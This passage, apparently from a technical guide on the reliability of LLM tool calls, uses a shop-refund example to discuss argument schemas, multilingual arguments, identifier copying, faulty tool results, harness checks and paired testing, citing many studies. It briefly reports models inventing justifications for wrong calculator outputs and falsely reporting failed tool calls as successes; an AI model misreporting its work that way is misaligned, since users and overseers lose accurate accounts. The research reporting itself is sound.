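An integer field would cost 0417 its leading zero, so the shop declares `card_last4` as text. That makes the right value possible, but it doesn't rule out the wrong one, since "417" is also text. The developer can close that gap by stating the format:

```json
"quantity":   { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
"card_last4": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}$" }
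```

The second line accepts exactly four digits, so "417" now causes an error and the model can try again. The first line now rejects 0 and −12 as well as "a dozen". A quantity of 10 and a card ending in "0471" still pass.

Xiong and colleagues give an example of the two kinds of error. A user asks about Australia, and the tool expects an abbreviated region. In one run, the model sends "Australia", which isn't abbreviated, so the call fails. In another, it sends "US", which is correctly abbreviated but is the wrong country. A stricter schema wouldn't prevent the second error, because it would still have to accept "US" for other users.

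Comparing fields with each other can catch errors that checking each field alone would miss. In the refund call, the amount should equal the quantity times the price times the exchange rate, or 12 × 8 × 1.10 = 105.60. If the model skips the conversion and sends 96, the check fails. But if it reads "a dozen" as 10 and correctly calculates 88 dollars, the check passes because the fields are consistent. Catching the wrong quantity requires comparing it with the customer's message.

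Some quantities are also hard to determine from the message alone. "All but three" means 17 on an order of 20, so the model needs the order record before it can write a number. "I dropped three and two came chipped" might mean a refund for two mugs or for five, depending on the shop's policy. All of these numbers are within the valid range for `quantity`, so a range check would not catch a wrong choice among them.

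### Requests in other languages

Suppose a Spanish customer asks about "una docena de tazas". The quantity is 12 in any language, but the right search term for `find_order` depends on the catalogue's language. If the shop lists its products in English, a search for "tazas" finds nothing, and the assistant may tell the customer that there is no such order.

*Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on requests from the Berkeley leaderboard translated into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo. The tools and the expected values stayed in English. The most common problem was that models understood the request and chose the right tool, but copied the foreign words straight into the arguments. These errors fell sharply when the key words in the request were left in English, and in some cases the models then did as well as they had with fully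 English requests, or better.

When requests were in Igbo, which is much rarer in training data, the models seldom copied Igbo words into arguments but misunderstood the request more often. A fix for one language may therefore not work for another.

Luo and colleagues tried three fixes that need no retraining: instructing the model to write all values in English, translating the request before it reached the model, and translating the values afterwards. Models followed the instruction inconsistently. Translating the request first generally worked better, because the translator had the whole sentence to work from. None of the three brought results up to the English level, and for Igbo they helped little or made things worse.

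Part of that remaining gap comes from the scoring, which required an exact match even though translation loses exact wording. For example, the researchers accepted a translation of "queen-size bed" as "a large bed", yet marked the model wrong for not recovering the original phrase. Some of these calls would have worked, but only with a search tool that tolerates near matches.

*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) requires values that come from the user to stay in the user's language unless the tool specifies another. If a user asks in Spanish to add "pan sin gluten" to a food order, the model should pass "pan sin gluten", and "gluten-free bread" counts as an error. Luo and colleagues would have scored "gluten-free bread" as correct and "pan sin gluten" as an error.

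Before any extra training, the open model Qwen2.5-14B supplied all the required argument names in 91.5 per cent of Chauhan's test cases, but used the right language in only 52.3 per cent and got the whole call right in 32.3 per cent. The researchers picked cases where language mattered or where a model had already failed in this way, so these are not typical requests. They made up about 16 per cent of the full dataset.

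Training on correct Spanish examples raised the share of fully correct calls to 67.4 per cent, but the model's score on a set of English math problems dropped from 70.8 to 62.2. With reinforcement learning that rewarded using the right language, 55.3 per cent of calls were fully correct and the math score was almost unchanged. A team that retrains a model to fix its arguments should therefore check what else has changed.

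The two studies disagree about the right answer because it depends on the tool. The shop's catalogue search needs English, while a field for the text to engrave on a mug needs the customer's exact words. A model given only the argument names `query` and `text` has to guess which rule applies. *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs* (2025) also found that formatting rules caused more trouble than comprehension, and it suggests stating the expected format and language in each argument's description. The shop's descriptions could be "Search term in English; translate if necessary" and "Text to engrave, exactly as the customer wrote it". Models only sometimes obeyed Luo's general instruction to use English, so these descriptions need testing too.

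*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) attributes the language problem to a mismatch between training and use. Models train mostly on English requests, where copying the user's words gives the value the tool expects, so they also copy words from requests in other languages and give the tool the wrong value.

Models can also fail when an argument must be a specific code. In *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages* (2026), models had access to language tools that take a short code for each language. Depending on the model, only 11.5 to 74.5 per cent of the codes sent were supported for the text in question. For Komi-Zyrian, models tried "kv", "kom", "komi-zyrian", "kz", "kmz" and "kmm" before any of them tried "kpv", the correct code. Several of these are sensible guesses, and "kv" is a real code for Komi in another part of the same international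 standard. With a list of permitted codes in the schema, the models wouldn't have needed to guess, although they could still have chosen a permitted code for the wrong language.

The language of the tool descriptions also affects how many tasks models complete. In *SEATauBench* (2026), models completed 68 per cent of tasks on the first try when every description was in English, and 55 per cent when the descriptions were spread over five languages. Most of the drop came with the first added language, so even one group of tools described in a foreign language may cause much of it.

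Apparent differences between languages can also be differences in style. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) tested two small models that chose the right tool but did not copy multi-word search terms in full. The apparent effect of language came largely from how the test requests were built, and terse phrasing did more harm than a change of language. To separate these causes, a developer needs the same requests in each language and each style. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) uses a similar design, pairing Arabic and English requests with Arabic and English tool descriptions in all four combinations. *MASSIVE-Agents*, by Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues, provides 47,020 test requests in 52 languages.

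### Long identifiers

To use an order number as an argument, a model only has to copy it, and models are very good at copying. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other leading models could repeat strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly, but sometimes failed badly on strings with long runs of one letter, either stopping early or continuing far past the end. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3.5 gave 112 empty answers on repetitive strings and none on random ones.

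Language models commonly copy a string by matching the last few characters they have written to the same characters in the source, then writing whatever comes next there. This works in a random string, where a few characters are enough to identify the place, but in a run of 300 identical letters every position looks the same, so the model has to track its progress another way. Tokenisation can also obscure the length. One of OpenAI's tokenisers turns 300 letter b's into 75 copies of the token "bbbb", and 302 into the same 75 plus one "bb".

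Most identifiers are shorter than these strings and have no such runs, so the shop's B-2291 is safe enough. A number padded with many zeros is more like the difficult strings. Identifiers that resemble each other might also cause copying errors. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) lists the kinds of identifier that deployed tools show to models, including simple counters, codes based on creation time and codes with random parts. Two time-based codes created moments apart begin with the same characters. If both are in the context, a model that finds its place by matching could start copying one and finish with the other. Guo and colleagues did not test this, but a developer can easily do so with pairs of real order numbers.

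Longer lists are also harder to copy exactly. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested models on copying lists of high-precision numbers into a program. Some handled 100 numbers reliably, but none copied 300 or 500 without an error. The scoring counted a number as wrong even if only its format had changed, so the real error rate may be lower. Still, a model shouldn't retype a list of 300 refunds when the harness can pass the file directly between tools.

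Copying from an image, such as a customer's screenshot of an order confirmation, is riskier than copying from text. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), models transcribed pages from images with high word accuracy, but many of the remaining errors were in long strings of digits, where the models miscounted zeros or swapped adjacent digits. Averaging accuracy over all words hides these errors. If a model reads each digit correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, about 1.6 per cent of 16-digit numbers will contain a mistake (1 − 0.999¹⁶).

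The simplest precaution is to give the model less to copy. Anthropic found that Claude made fewer things up in retrieval tasks when tools returned meaningful names, or small numbers counting from zero, instead of long random codes, but it gives no figures for the improvement. The shop's harness could label a customer's orders 0, 1 and 2, accept one of those labels from the model, and substitute the full order number. This removes copying errors, but if the model confuses 1 with 2, it selects another real order from the same customer, and a format check would not detect the mistake. A label such as "20 mugs, 3 March" is safer because it describes the order.

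Lin and colleagues check where each value came from as well as whether it is correct, because a model can copy an identifier exactly and still have the wrong one. In their example, a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge, C2, but the model has looked up only charge C1, which was for 49.99 dollars. The model has no grounds for refunding 49.99 dollars on C2, even if that turns out to be the right amount. The test counts such a refund as a failure, because a model that takes values from the wrong record will eventually get one wrong when the records differ. The same rule covers values that pass between tools. If a refund returns the identifier R42, a later message about that refund has to use R42.

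### Problems stated in formal language

Some tools take a whole problem as their argument. A solver searches for the best answer that meets a set of conditions, and a proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from the last. Both do these jobs far more reliably than a language model. But the model has to write the conditions or the statement to prove, and the tool has no access to the original question.

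The calculator in Jurassic-X was a simple case. If the model turns "the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8" into (2 + 4) × 8, the calculator correctly returns 48, but the answer to the question is 34.

A single symbol in a constraint can change a solver's answer. Suppose mugs cost 8 euros each, or 36 euros for a box of six, and a customer wants eleven mugs as cheaply as possible. If the model requires the number of mugs to *equal* 11, the best solution is one box and five single mugs, for 76 euros. If it requires *at least* 11, the best solution is two boxes, for 72 euros. Both solutions are correct for the constraint given, and only the customer can say whether a twelfth mug is acceptable.

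A proof carries even more authority, so a mistake in the statement is easier to overlook. Suppose the shop wants proof that its refunds never exceed what a customer paid. A model might express this by saying that the amount paid minus the amount refunded is never below zero. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, that could look like this:

```lean
theorem balance_ok (paid refunded : Nat) : 0 ≤ paid - refunded :=
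  Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts the proof, but the proof doesn't establish anything about refunds. `Nat` is the type of natural numbers, which have no negatives, and Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero. The statement therefore holds for any refund, even one of 200 euros on a payment of 160. If the model had declared the amounts as integers, the difference would be −40 and the statement would be false. As with the card number, the model chose the wrong type, but here the type is valid, so Lean reports no error.

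A proof is also empty if its assumptions contradict each other. If a statement assumes that an order is both paid and unpaid, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, including that every refund is correct.

Asking a model to translate the formal statement back into English is a reasonable check, but it could miss the error in `balance_ok` because the model might translate it as "the balance never falls below zero", which is what the shop asked for. Testing a case with a known answer works better. With 160 paid and 200 refunded, the shop's rule is broken, so a correct statement should evaluate to false, but `balance_ok` evaluates to true.

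## Reading what a tool returns

Suppose the shop's assistant reads "a dozen" correctly and sends 96 euros to `convert_currency`. The day's rate is 1.10, so the answer should be 105.60 dollars. But the tool keeps rates in a cache to save on fees, the cache stopped updating six weeks ago, and the tool returns this:

```json
{ "rate": 1.02, "amount_usd": 97.92 }
```

Both values are numbers, as the model expects, and 96 × 1.02 is 97.92. Comparing the refund with quantity × price × rate doesn't reveal the error, because that check uses the same outdated rate. The model copies 97.92 into `issue_refund`, and the customer receives $7.68 too little.

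When a tool returns a result, the model has to tell whether the result is sound, extract the part it needs (here `amount_usd`, not `rate`), and change its plan if the result is unusable. In experiments that score these steps separately, models often succeed at one and fail at the next.

The first job is close to impossible with the stale rate, because nothing in the result shows its age. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of wrong tool results in e-commerce, lists outdated values among seven kinds of silent error. It leaves them out of its tests because a model can recognise them only with dated evidence, which the model doesn't have. The assistant could compare 1.02 with the rates it remembers from training, but those are probably even older.

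### Noticing that something is wrong

Kraishan measured noticing separately from what the model did next. The experiment used 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, set in simulated systems such as a travel agency and a trading account. The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning version and an ordinary one: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Every model ran every task twice under each of five conditions. The Claude pair then repeated the whole set with an extra instruction, bringing the total to 1,920 trials.

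One condition had no fault. In the others, a single fault struck partway through the task:

- The call timed out.
- The tool was no longer available.
- The tool rejected an argument name, as if a developer had renamed it.
- The call succeeded but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with an item missing.

The first three faults are obvious, but the last is subtle. A separate language model read one call, its result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge wasn't told which trials had faults, and its labels matched a human coder's in 85.9 per cent of the cases that both labelled.

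| What the tool returned | Trials | Treated as a problem (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3 |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8 |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8 |

The last row is needed to interpret the other two, because an agent that reported a problem with every result would score 100 per cent in all three without detecting anything. Agents reported problems with 58.8 per cent of the wrong values, but also with more than a quarter of the correct results, so some of the apparent catches probably had nothing to do with the wrong value.

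If agents raise these unrelated complaints equally often whether or not the value is wrong, about 73.2 per cent of wrong values would have drawn none of them. The extra 32.0 points came from this group, so the wrong value itself prompted a complaint in about 44 per cent of the cases where it could have made a difference (32.0 / 73.2). The same rough correction gives 88 per cent for explicit errors.

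Agents noticed the three loud faults at almost the same rate, between 91.2 and 91.6 per cent, even though the faults call for different responses. Agents seem to react to the error message and pay much less attention to whether a value makes sense. The shop's stale rate is only about 7 per cent too low, which is a smaller error than in any of the shifted numbers in this experiment, so an agent would presumably miss it more often.

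Zhang and colleagues found that ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, noticed a smaller share of silent errors than Kraishan's did, between 20.8 and 33.6 per cent. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues credited a model only if it both identified the problem and took some action to fix it.

### When a warning helps

Kraishan tested an obvious remedy by adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what it expected. The rate at which the agent noticed problems rose by 0.6 points for the ordinary Claude model and 2.5 points for the reasoning version, both within chance variation. The rate for wrong values fell from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent.

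An earlier experiment found that a warning worked. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), together with the output of a broken calculator. The calculator changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign. Models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it, and some did far worse than without a calculator.

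The warning said that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked the model to verify the output. When models also reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46 to 81 per cent and Command-R+'s from 60 to 84. GPT-4 gained only three points and Gemini 1.5 gained two, but they had started at 86 and 93 per cent.

Kraishan suggests that the difference comes from the task. Sun's models judged one output on request, while Kraishan's had to spot a problem in the middle of a longer job. Another difference is that a warning about simple arithmetic prompts a model to use knowledge it already has, but a model can't work out a bank balance or today's exchange rate that way.

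Sun's second experiment supports this explanation. Models judged the output of two tools used by a simulated household robot, one that identified objects in an image and one that planned movements. The models had no sum to redo, and when they reasoned step by step, the same warning changed scores by at most two points in either direction. They were still making single judgments on request, so the length of the task can't be the whole explanation.

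Warnings can also cause false alarms. When Sun's models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, the warning made the smaller ones reject far more answers, including correct ones. Models rejected wrong answers more often when many characters had changed, while the size of the numerical error mattered less. This is a problem for amounts of money, where one wrong digit can make a large difference.

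A stronger instruction can change behaviour in the middle of a task. Zhang and colleagues tested a prompt that makes the model consider, as a separate step before using any result, whether to trust the result or verify it. All three models noticed more errors and went back to the source more often, and GLM-5.2 did so more than three times as often. But their success on the tasks rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't complete any more tasks.

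### From noticing to recovering

Kraishan's comparison of reasoning and ordinary models also shows that noticing and acting are separate. In each cell, the reasoning version comes first.

| Pair | Noticed the fault (%) | Changed its next action (%) | Recovered (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.0 / 88.2 | 75.2 / 70.8 | 66.5 / 68.3 |
| DeepSeek | 78.6 / 82.5 | 74.6 / 65.9 | 38.9 / 42.1 |
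| Qwen3 | 67.5 / 84.0 | 92.6 / 74.8 | 44.2 / 46.6 |

Across all pairs, reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. Only the Qwen pair shows both effects clearly. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. Changing the next action isn't always an improvement, because the best response to a timeout is often to repeat the same call, which this measure counts as a failure to change plan. These results give reason not to assume that a reasoning model will be more careful with tool results, but three pairs are too few to establish that it will be less careful.

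Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the final state of the simulated system after a run with a fault with its final state after a fault-free run by the same model. Because language models vary from run to run, two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time. The figure was close to that baseline after a wrong value (60.4 per cent), a timeout (59.6) and a renamed argument (59.2). Only a missing tool clearly did damage, lowering the figure to 39.9 per cent, though all four faults would have looked harmful without the fault-free baseline.

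The result for wrong values is less reassuring than it looks, because an agent could tell the user something false and still count as recovered. The fault changed only what the agent read and left the simulated system intact. The measure would detect the shop's error, because the wrong number goes into a payment in that case.

Noticing the fault also did little to predict recovery. Agents recovered in 55.6 per cent of trials when they noticed it and 55.7 per cent when they didn't. This is partly because agents often missed wrong values, which rarely changed the final state anyway. Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, but the link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running.

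Zhang and colleagues followed this chain more closely. They took real workflows from an e-commerce platform, stopped each at a chosen point (167 points in all), and gave every model the same history with a correct value, a wrong value or an explicit error. Success rates ranged from 71.6 to 82.7 per cent with the correct value, 50.7 to 56.4 per cent with an explicit error, and 27.7 to 40.3 per cent with a wrong value.

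Even when a model noticed the wrong value, it often didn't call the tool again. Runs in which the model noticed but didn't call again succeeded 38.7 per cent of the time, compared with 65.5 per cent when it did. In 87 of the 147 runs with a repeat call, the model got the correct value. In the other 60, it got a result that matched neither the correct value nor the wrong one, though some of these results were still usable.

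Some agents received good evidence but failed to extract the right part. One received two groups of topics and merged them instead of choosing one as instructed. Another worked out the correct timestamps and used them in its next call, but then redefined the period and picked the wrong comment. Others added claims that the result didn't support. Models can also leave a correct result out of the answer, as in Soni's "result-ignore" cases. ToolRobustBench tests for this directly.

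Wrong categories did more damage than wrong entities or attributes. If a profile tool says that a fan of local football is interested in "blockchain", the label is valid, and a model can detect the error only by checking the label against the rest of the profile. Errors near the start of a workflow were easier to notice but harder to recover from, perhaps because more steps depended on them.

### Using another tool

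Once a model notices a bad result, it can retry, switch to another tool or stop. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Most tasks can be completed in more than one way. A tool can give an explicit error or a wrong result, and either fault can be temporary, so that a retry works, or permanent. If the fault is permanent and no alternative exists, the model should stop and report it.

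Nine models ran the tasks with a standard prompt and again with one that warned of failures. The warning told the model to check that fields were present and values reasonable, mentioned that other combinations of tools might work, and explained when to stop. The table gives the share of tasks completed by three of the models.

| Model and prompt | Temporary error (%) | Permanent error (%) | Temporary wrong result (%) | Permanent wrong result (%) |
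|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 49.00 | 27.00 | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 75.50 | 39.50 | 27.75 | 25.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 59.75 | 30.00 | 6.75 | 9.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 65.25 | 42.50 | 43.25 | 34.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, standard | 42.25 | 18.75 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, warned | 48.75 | 24.00 | 9.50 | 6.00 |

Without faults, Claude completed 77 per cent of the tasks, Gemini 71.25 and Qwen 42. When a tool temporarily returned a wrong result, all three completed less than 7 per cent with the standard prompt, although calling the tool again would have fixed the error.

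The warning helped much more here than in Kraishan's experiment, even though these were also long tasks. It was more specific, and many of ToolMaze's wrong results were self-contradictory, physically impossible or missing a required field. A model told to look for such flaws can find them in the result itself. The stale exchange rate has no such flaw, so this warning probably wouldn't help the shop.

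Zhu and colleagues also counted how often models responded correctly to a fault, whether or not they finished the task. With the warning, this recovery rate was on average 37 points lower for wrong results than for explicit errors. The gap was 54 points for temporary faults and 21 for permanent ones. The permanent gap was smaller because models recovered from only 38 per cent of permanent explicit errors, which limited how much lower the rate for wrong results could be.

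Models recovered best when the failed tool had a direct substitute, less well when the alternative was a different chain of several tools, and worst when a task had many such branches. The tasks with many branches were also longer, averaging 11 calls compared with fewer than 7 for the others, so length may account for some of the drop. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 points in ordinary task success but only 4.88 in recovery. The models came from different developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it gives little reason to expect that a larger model will solve the problem.

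Models complete more tasks after a faulty tool result when they are told which other tools they could use. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) ran automatic checks on tool results in some of ToolMaze's harder tasks. When a result failed a check, the harness passed it to the model with a note describing the fault and listing tools that might do the same job. Across four models, completed tasks rose from 35 to 90 out of 320. In a follow-up on other tasks, a note without the list did no better than no note, while restoring the list added 11.4 points. A generic warning did about as well as a precise description of the fault, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

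If the shop had a second tool for exchange rates, its assistant would therefore need to be told that the two are interchangeable. The shop could name the other tool in the description of `convert_currency`, or in a message that the harness adds whenever a conversion fails a check.

### Training models to recover

Developers can also train models to recover from tool failures. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained four open models on more than 50,000 examples of tool use, about 80 per cent of which contained a failure and a recovery from it. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, guided by a catalogue of known errors and remedies. When in use, the trained model also matches the failure it meets to the most similar of about 55 catalogued failures and follows the advice for that one.

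Training raised the recovery rate on the main test from 23.75 to 89.68 per cent for Gemma and from 21.83 to 79.77 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. It cut the share of failures that Llama falsely reported as successes from 82 to 19 per cent. Training also increased Gemma's average number of steps per task from about 2.1 to 3.2.

Much of the gain came from the catalogue lookup. Without it, the trained Gemma recovered from 61.4 per cent of failures and the trained Llama from 48.6 per cent. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the answers, so the test shared many assumptions with the training data. Most of the published examples are explicit errors, such as timeouts, refused permissions and malformed data. PALADIN is good evidence that small models can learn what to do after an error message, but it provides little evidence about whether they would treat a rate of 1.02 as suspect.

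*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) separates training from the information a model has while working. The faults in its tests included explicit errors and stale, partial or false values. Each call had a 40 per cent chance of a fault, up to five per task, which is far worse than most real services. With these faults, a small Qwen3 model completed 20.1 per cent of retail tasks, compared with 64.3 per cent without them.

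Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 26.4 per cent. Giving the untrained model a summary of alternative tools, retry rules and past recovery rates raised it to 36.9 per cent, and the two together raised it to 40.8 per cent. The summary kept updating during the test according to whether earlier tasks had succeeded, which a live system may not know. The training did not reward stopping when no tool could help, so a developer would have to test that behaviour separately.

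### Checks a builder can add

The harness can check a result before the model sees it. For the shop's exchange rate, four checks are worth considering.

| Check | Rule for the exchange rate | Cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Accept only rates between 0.90 and 1.30 | Almost free to run, but someone must maintain the limits | Any wrong rate inside the limits, including 1.02 |
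| Freshness | Reject a rate more than 24 hours old | The tool must report the rate's age, and refunds wait if updates stop | A wrong rate with a recent date |
| Source | Require the approved provider and the pair EUR to USD | The tool must report both, and someone must maintain the list | An old or wrong rate from the approved provider |
| Second independent lookup | Hold the refund if two providers differ by more than 1 per cent | A second fee and a short delay on every refund | An error that both providers share, or one under 1 per cent |

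Narrowing the range to within 3 per cent of yesterday's rate would not catch the error, because yesterday's rate came from the same broken cache and was also 1.02. An alarm for a rate that hasn't moved for several days would work better.

The freshness check catches this fault directly, provided the tool returns more information:

```json
{
  "rate": 1.02,
  "amount_usd": 97.92,
  "from": "EUR",
  "to": "USD",
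  "source": "approved_provider",
  "as_of": "2026-03-02T09:00:00Z"
}
```

On 13 April, the harness calculates that the rate is 42 days old and rejects it. Ordinary code should do this, because the model may not have today's date. The developer also has to make sure that `as_of` is the time when the provider set the rate. If the cache puts the time of its own reply in `as_of`, every stale rate will look new.

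Calling `convert_currency` again would return the same 1.02 because the cache is stuck. In Zhang's benchmark, a second call could fetch the correct value because the researchers had corrupted only the first result. Here, the second lookup has to go to another provider that doesn't depend on the same data. If each provider is wrong once in 1,000 lookups and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same lookup about once in a million. If a tenth of those errors come from a shared feed, that rises to about once in 10,000.

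Developers can use software to find some of the rules instead of writing them all by hand. Panthi and Abdelfattah's software searched successful runs for patterns that always held, such as a price above zero, a status from a short list, dates in a certain order or a fixed arithmetic relation between two fields. It flagged 79.6 per cent of the wrong results in the harder ToolMaze tasks and 1.39 per cent of the correct ones.

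When real faults are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If one result in 1,000 is wrong, the software catches about 8 of the 10 wrong results in every 10,000. It also flags about 139 correct results, so only about one alarm in 18 is real. In tasks without any fault, the notes helped the agent finish five and made it fail five others.

The software did worse on faults modelled on real incidents, detecting about 46 per cent. In one set of runs, it caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 where the error was in plausible text. Rules of this kind also aren't designed to find instructions an attacker has hidden in a result.

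The incidents come from *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of a personal-assistant system that Wu built and runs. In one, a logging bug saved a web error page in a cache. The model treated the page as news and sent the user a confident report on a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). Checking that the cache held the expected kind of content could have prevented this.

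Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 silent failures that lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had more than 4,000 automated tests, but about 70 per cent of the failures were found only because a person reading the output noticed something odd. Wu counted only failures that the automated checks had missed at first, so the figure doesn't show how many faults such checks catch overall. It does suggest that someone at the shop should regularly compare a few refunds with that day's published rate.

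The harness also has to respond when a check fails. Panthi and Abdelfattah's notes were only advice, and agents switched to a suggested tool after just under half of them. Advice may be enough for a weather forecast, but for a refund the harness should block `issue_refund` until an exchange rate passes the check. Meanwhile, the assistant can tell the customer that the shop owes 96 euros and is still confirming the amount in dollars.

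## Testing each handoff and locating the fault

Most tests use well-formed requests and working tools, so they can miss faults such as a stale exchange rate that leads to an incorrect refund. A system can therefore have very high clean accuracy, which is the success rate on such tests, and still fail often in use.

Suppose the shop's assistant gets 0.5 per cent of usual requests wrong and 30 per cent of unusual ones. If u is the share of requests that are unusual, then

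overall error = (1 − u) × 0.5% + u × 30%.

When 5 per cent of requests are unusual, the overall error rate is about 2 per cent. If the shop starts selling abroad and the unusual share rises to 30 per cent, the error rate rises to about 9 per cent, although the assistant hasn't changed. In both situations, the assistant scores 99.5 per cent on a test of usual requests. Even at the lower share, unusual requests cause about three-quarters of the mistakes, so eliminating every mistake on usual requests would lower the overall error rate by less than half a percentage point.

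An overall score also doesn't show which handoff went wrong. To find out, the developer can take a case with a known correct answer, change one thing about it, and compare the two results.

### Building pairs of cases

The developer first replaces the real tools with simulated ones that always return the same result for the same arguments, so no test pays out real money and no outside service can affect the outcome. The developer then writes down the correct calls and results for an ordinary case, such as the refund for a dozen mugs: order B-2291, 96 euros converted to 105.60 dollars, and one payment to the card ending 0417.

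That case is the unchanged twin. Each changed twin differs from it in one place, and the developer decides on the right response before running it.

| Where the change enters | Changed twin | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Tool listing | `issue_refund` becomes `pay_out_v2`, with the same description | The same refund |
| Request | "A dozen mugs" becomes "12 mugs" | The same refund |
| Request | "A dozen mugs" becomes "ten mugs" | A refund of 88.00 dollars for 10 mugs |
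| Tool result | The conversion result has the rate but no `amount_usd` | The same refund, worked out from the rate |
| Tool result | The conversion result has neither value | No refund yet, and a message explaining why |
| Running the tool | `convert_currency` times out once | A retry, then the same refund |
| Running the tool | `issue_refund` pays, then times out before confirming | A call to `refund_status` before any second payment |

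Some changes should alter the outcome. Without them, a model that refunded twelve mugs whatever the customer wrote would pass.

If the developer renames a tool and rewords the request in the same test, a failure could come from either change. Combinations are worth testing once the developer knows the effect of each change alone.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applies the same idea to whole tasks, borrowing from metamorphic testing. The tester specifies how the outcome should respond to a change in the input, which is often easier than specifying every acceptable output. The benchmark checks the final state of the simulated system, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed booking, and ignores the wording of the reply. For the shop, the correct final state is a single payment of the right amount to the right card. The developer should still keep a record of the calls, because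 a model can reach the right state by a lucky guess.

### Separating the change from chance

A model can give different answers to the same input, so the change between twins doesn't always cause a difference in their results. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 19 tasks ten times on each of six models, with identical inputs and simulated tools. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 and their arguments scored 0.69. The final replies matched word for word less than 5 per cent of the time.

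The developer therefore needs to run both twins several times, with the same settings as the live system. Yagubyan found no clear link between varying arguments and failed tasks, probably because many of the differences were only phrasing, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. Any difference in a refund amount matters, so a test should compare amounts exactly and search terms more loosely.

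Average scores can hide how a change affects individual cases. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard in four harmless variants, including one that removed extra spaces and one that put labels around the request. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 81.7 per cent of runs with the labels and 81.5 per cent with a generic opening instruction. Yet 20 of the 750 matched runs had different outcomes, with 11 succeeding only with the labels and 9 only with the instruction.

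Chen and colleagues report that rewording varied the results 11 to 58 times as much as rerunning the tasks. These ratios are misleading because they compare variation in single cases with variation in the average of 150 cases, and an average naturally varies much less. On the same scale, the effect is more modest. For the smaller of two Llama models, about 0.1 per cent of outcomes differed between identical runs and 2.7 per cent between a typical pair of wordings. For Gemini, the figures were a little over 1 per cent and 3.5 per cent. For the larger Llama, both were about 1 per cent, so the rewording may have had no effect.

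Suppose the shop runs 200 pairs, and a new tool name breaks 12 cases that used to work and fixes 3 that used to fail. The other 185 pairs agree, so they provide no evidence of a change in either direction. If the new name made no difference, each of the 15 switches would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen about 3.5 per cent of the time. The name is probably at fault, though a developer who tried twenty harmless names would expect about one such result by chance.

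Pairing also reduces the number of cases needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended comparing models question by question for this reason, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the effect for a programming test of 164 questions. If two models each score about 50 per cent and their averages are treated as unrelated, the gap between them must be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing them question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4. Twins share a starting case just as two models share a question, so a developer can expect a similar benefit.

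### Where models fail most

ToolRobustBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in August 2026, applies paired testing to single tool calls. It has 40 simulated tools in 12 groups, such as weather, travel and customer support, and the main experiment used 16 of the tools. In one starting task, a user wants to travel from a hotel to an expo by metro and asks for "the way to go, not just the time". The right tool is `calculate_route`, and the tempting wrong one is `estimate_travel_time`.

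The researchers made 14 kinds of change, in four families:

- **Tool listing:** obscure tool names, vaguer descriptions, or tools that sound alike.
- **Request:** indirect wording, missing details, distractions or contradictions.
- **Tool result:** rearranged fields, missing information, wrong values or competing answers.
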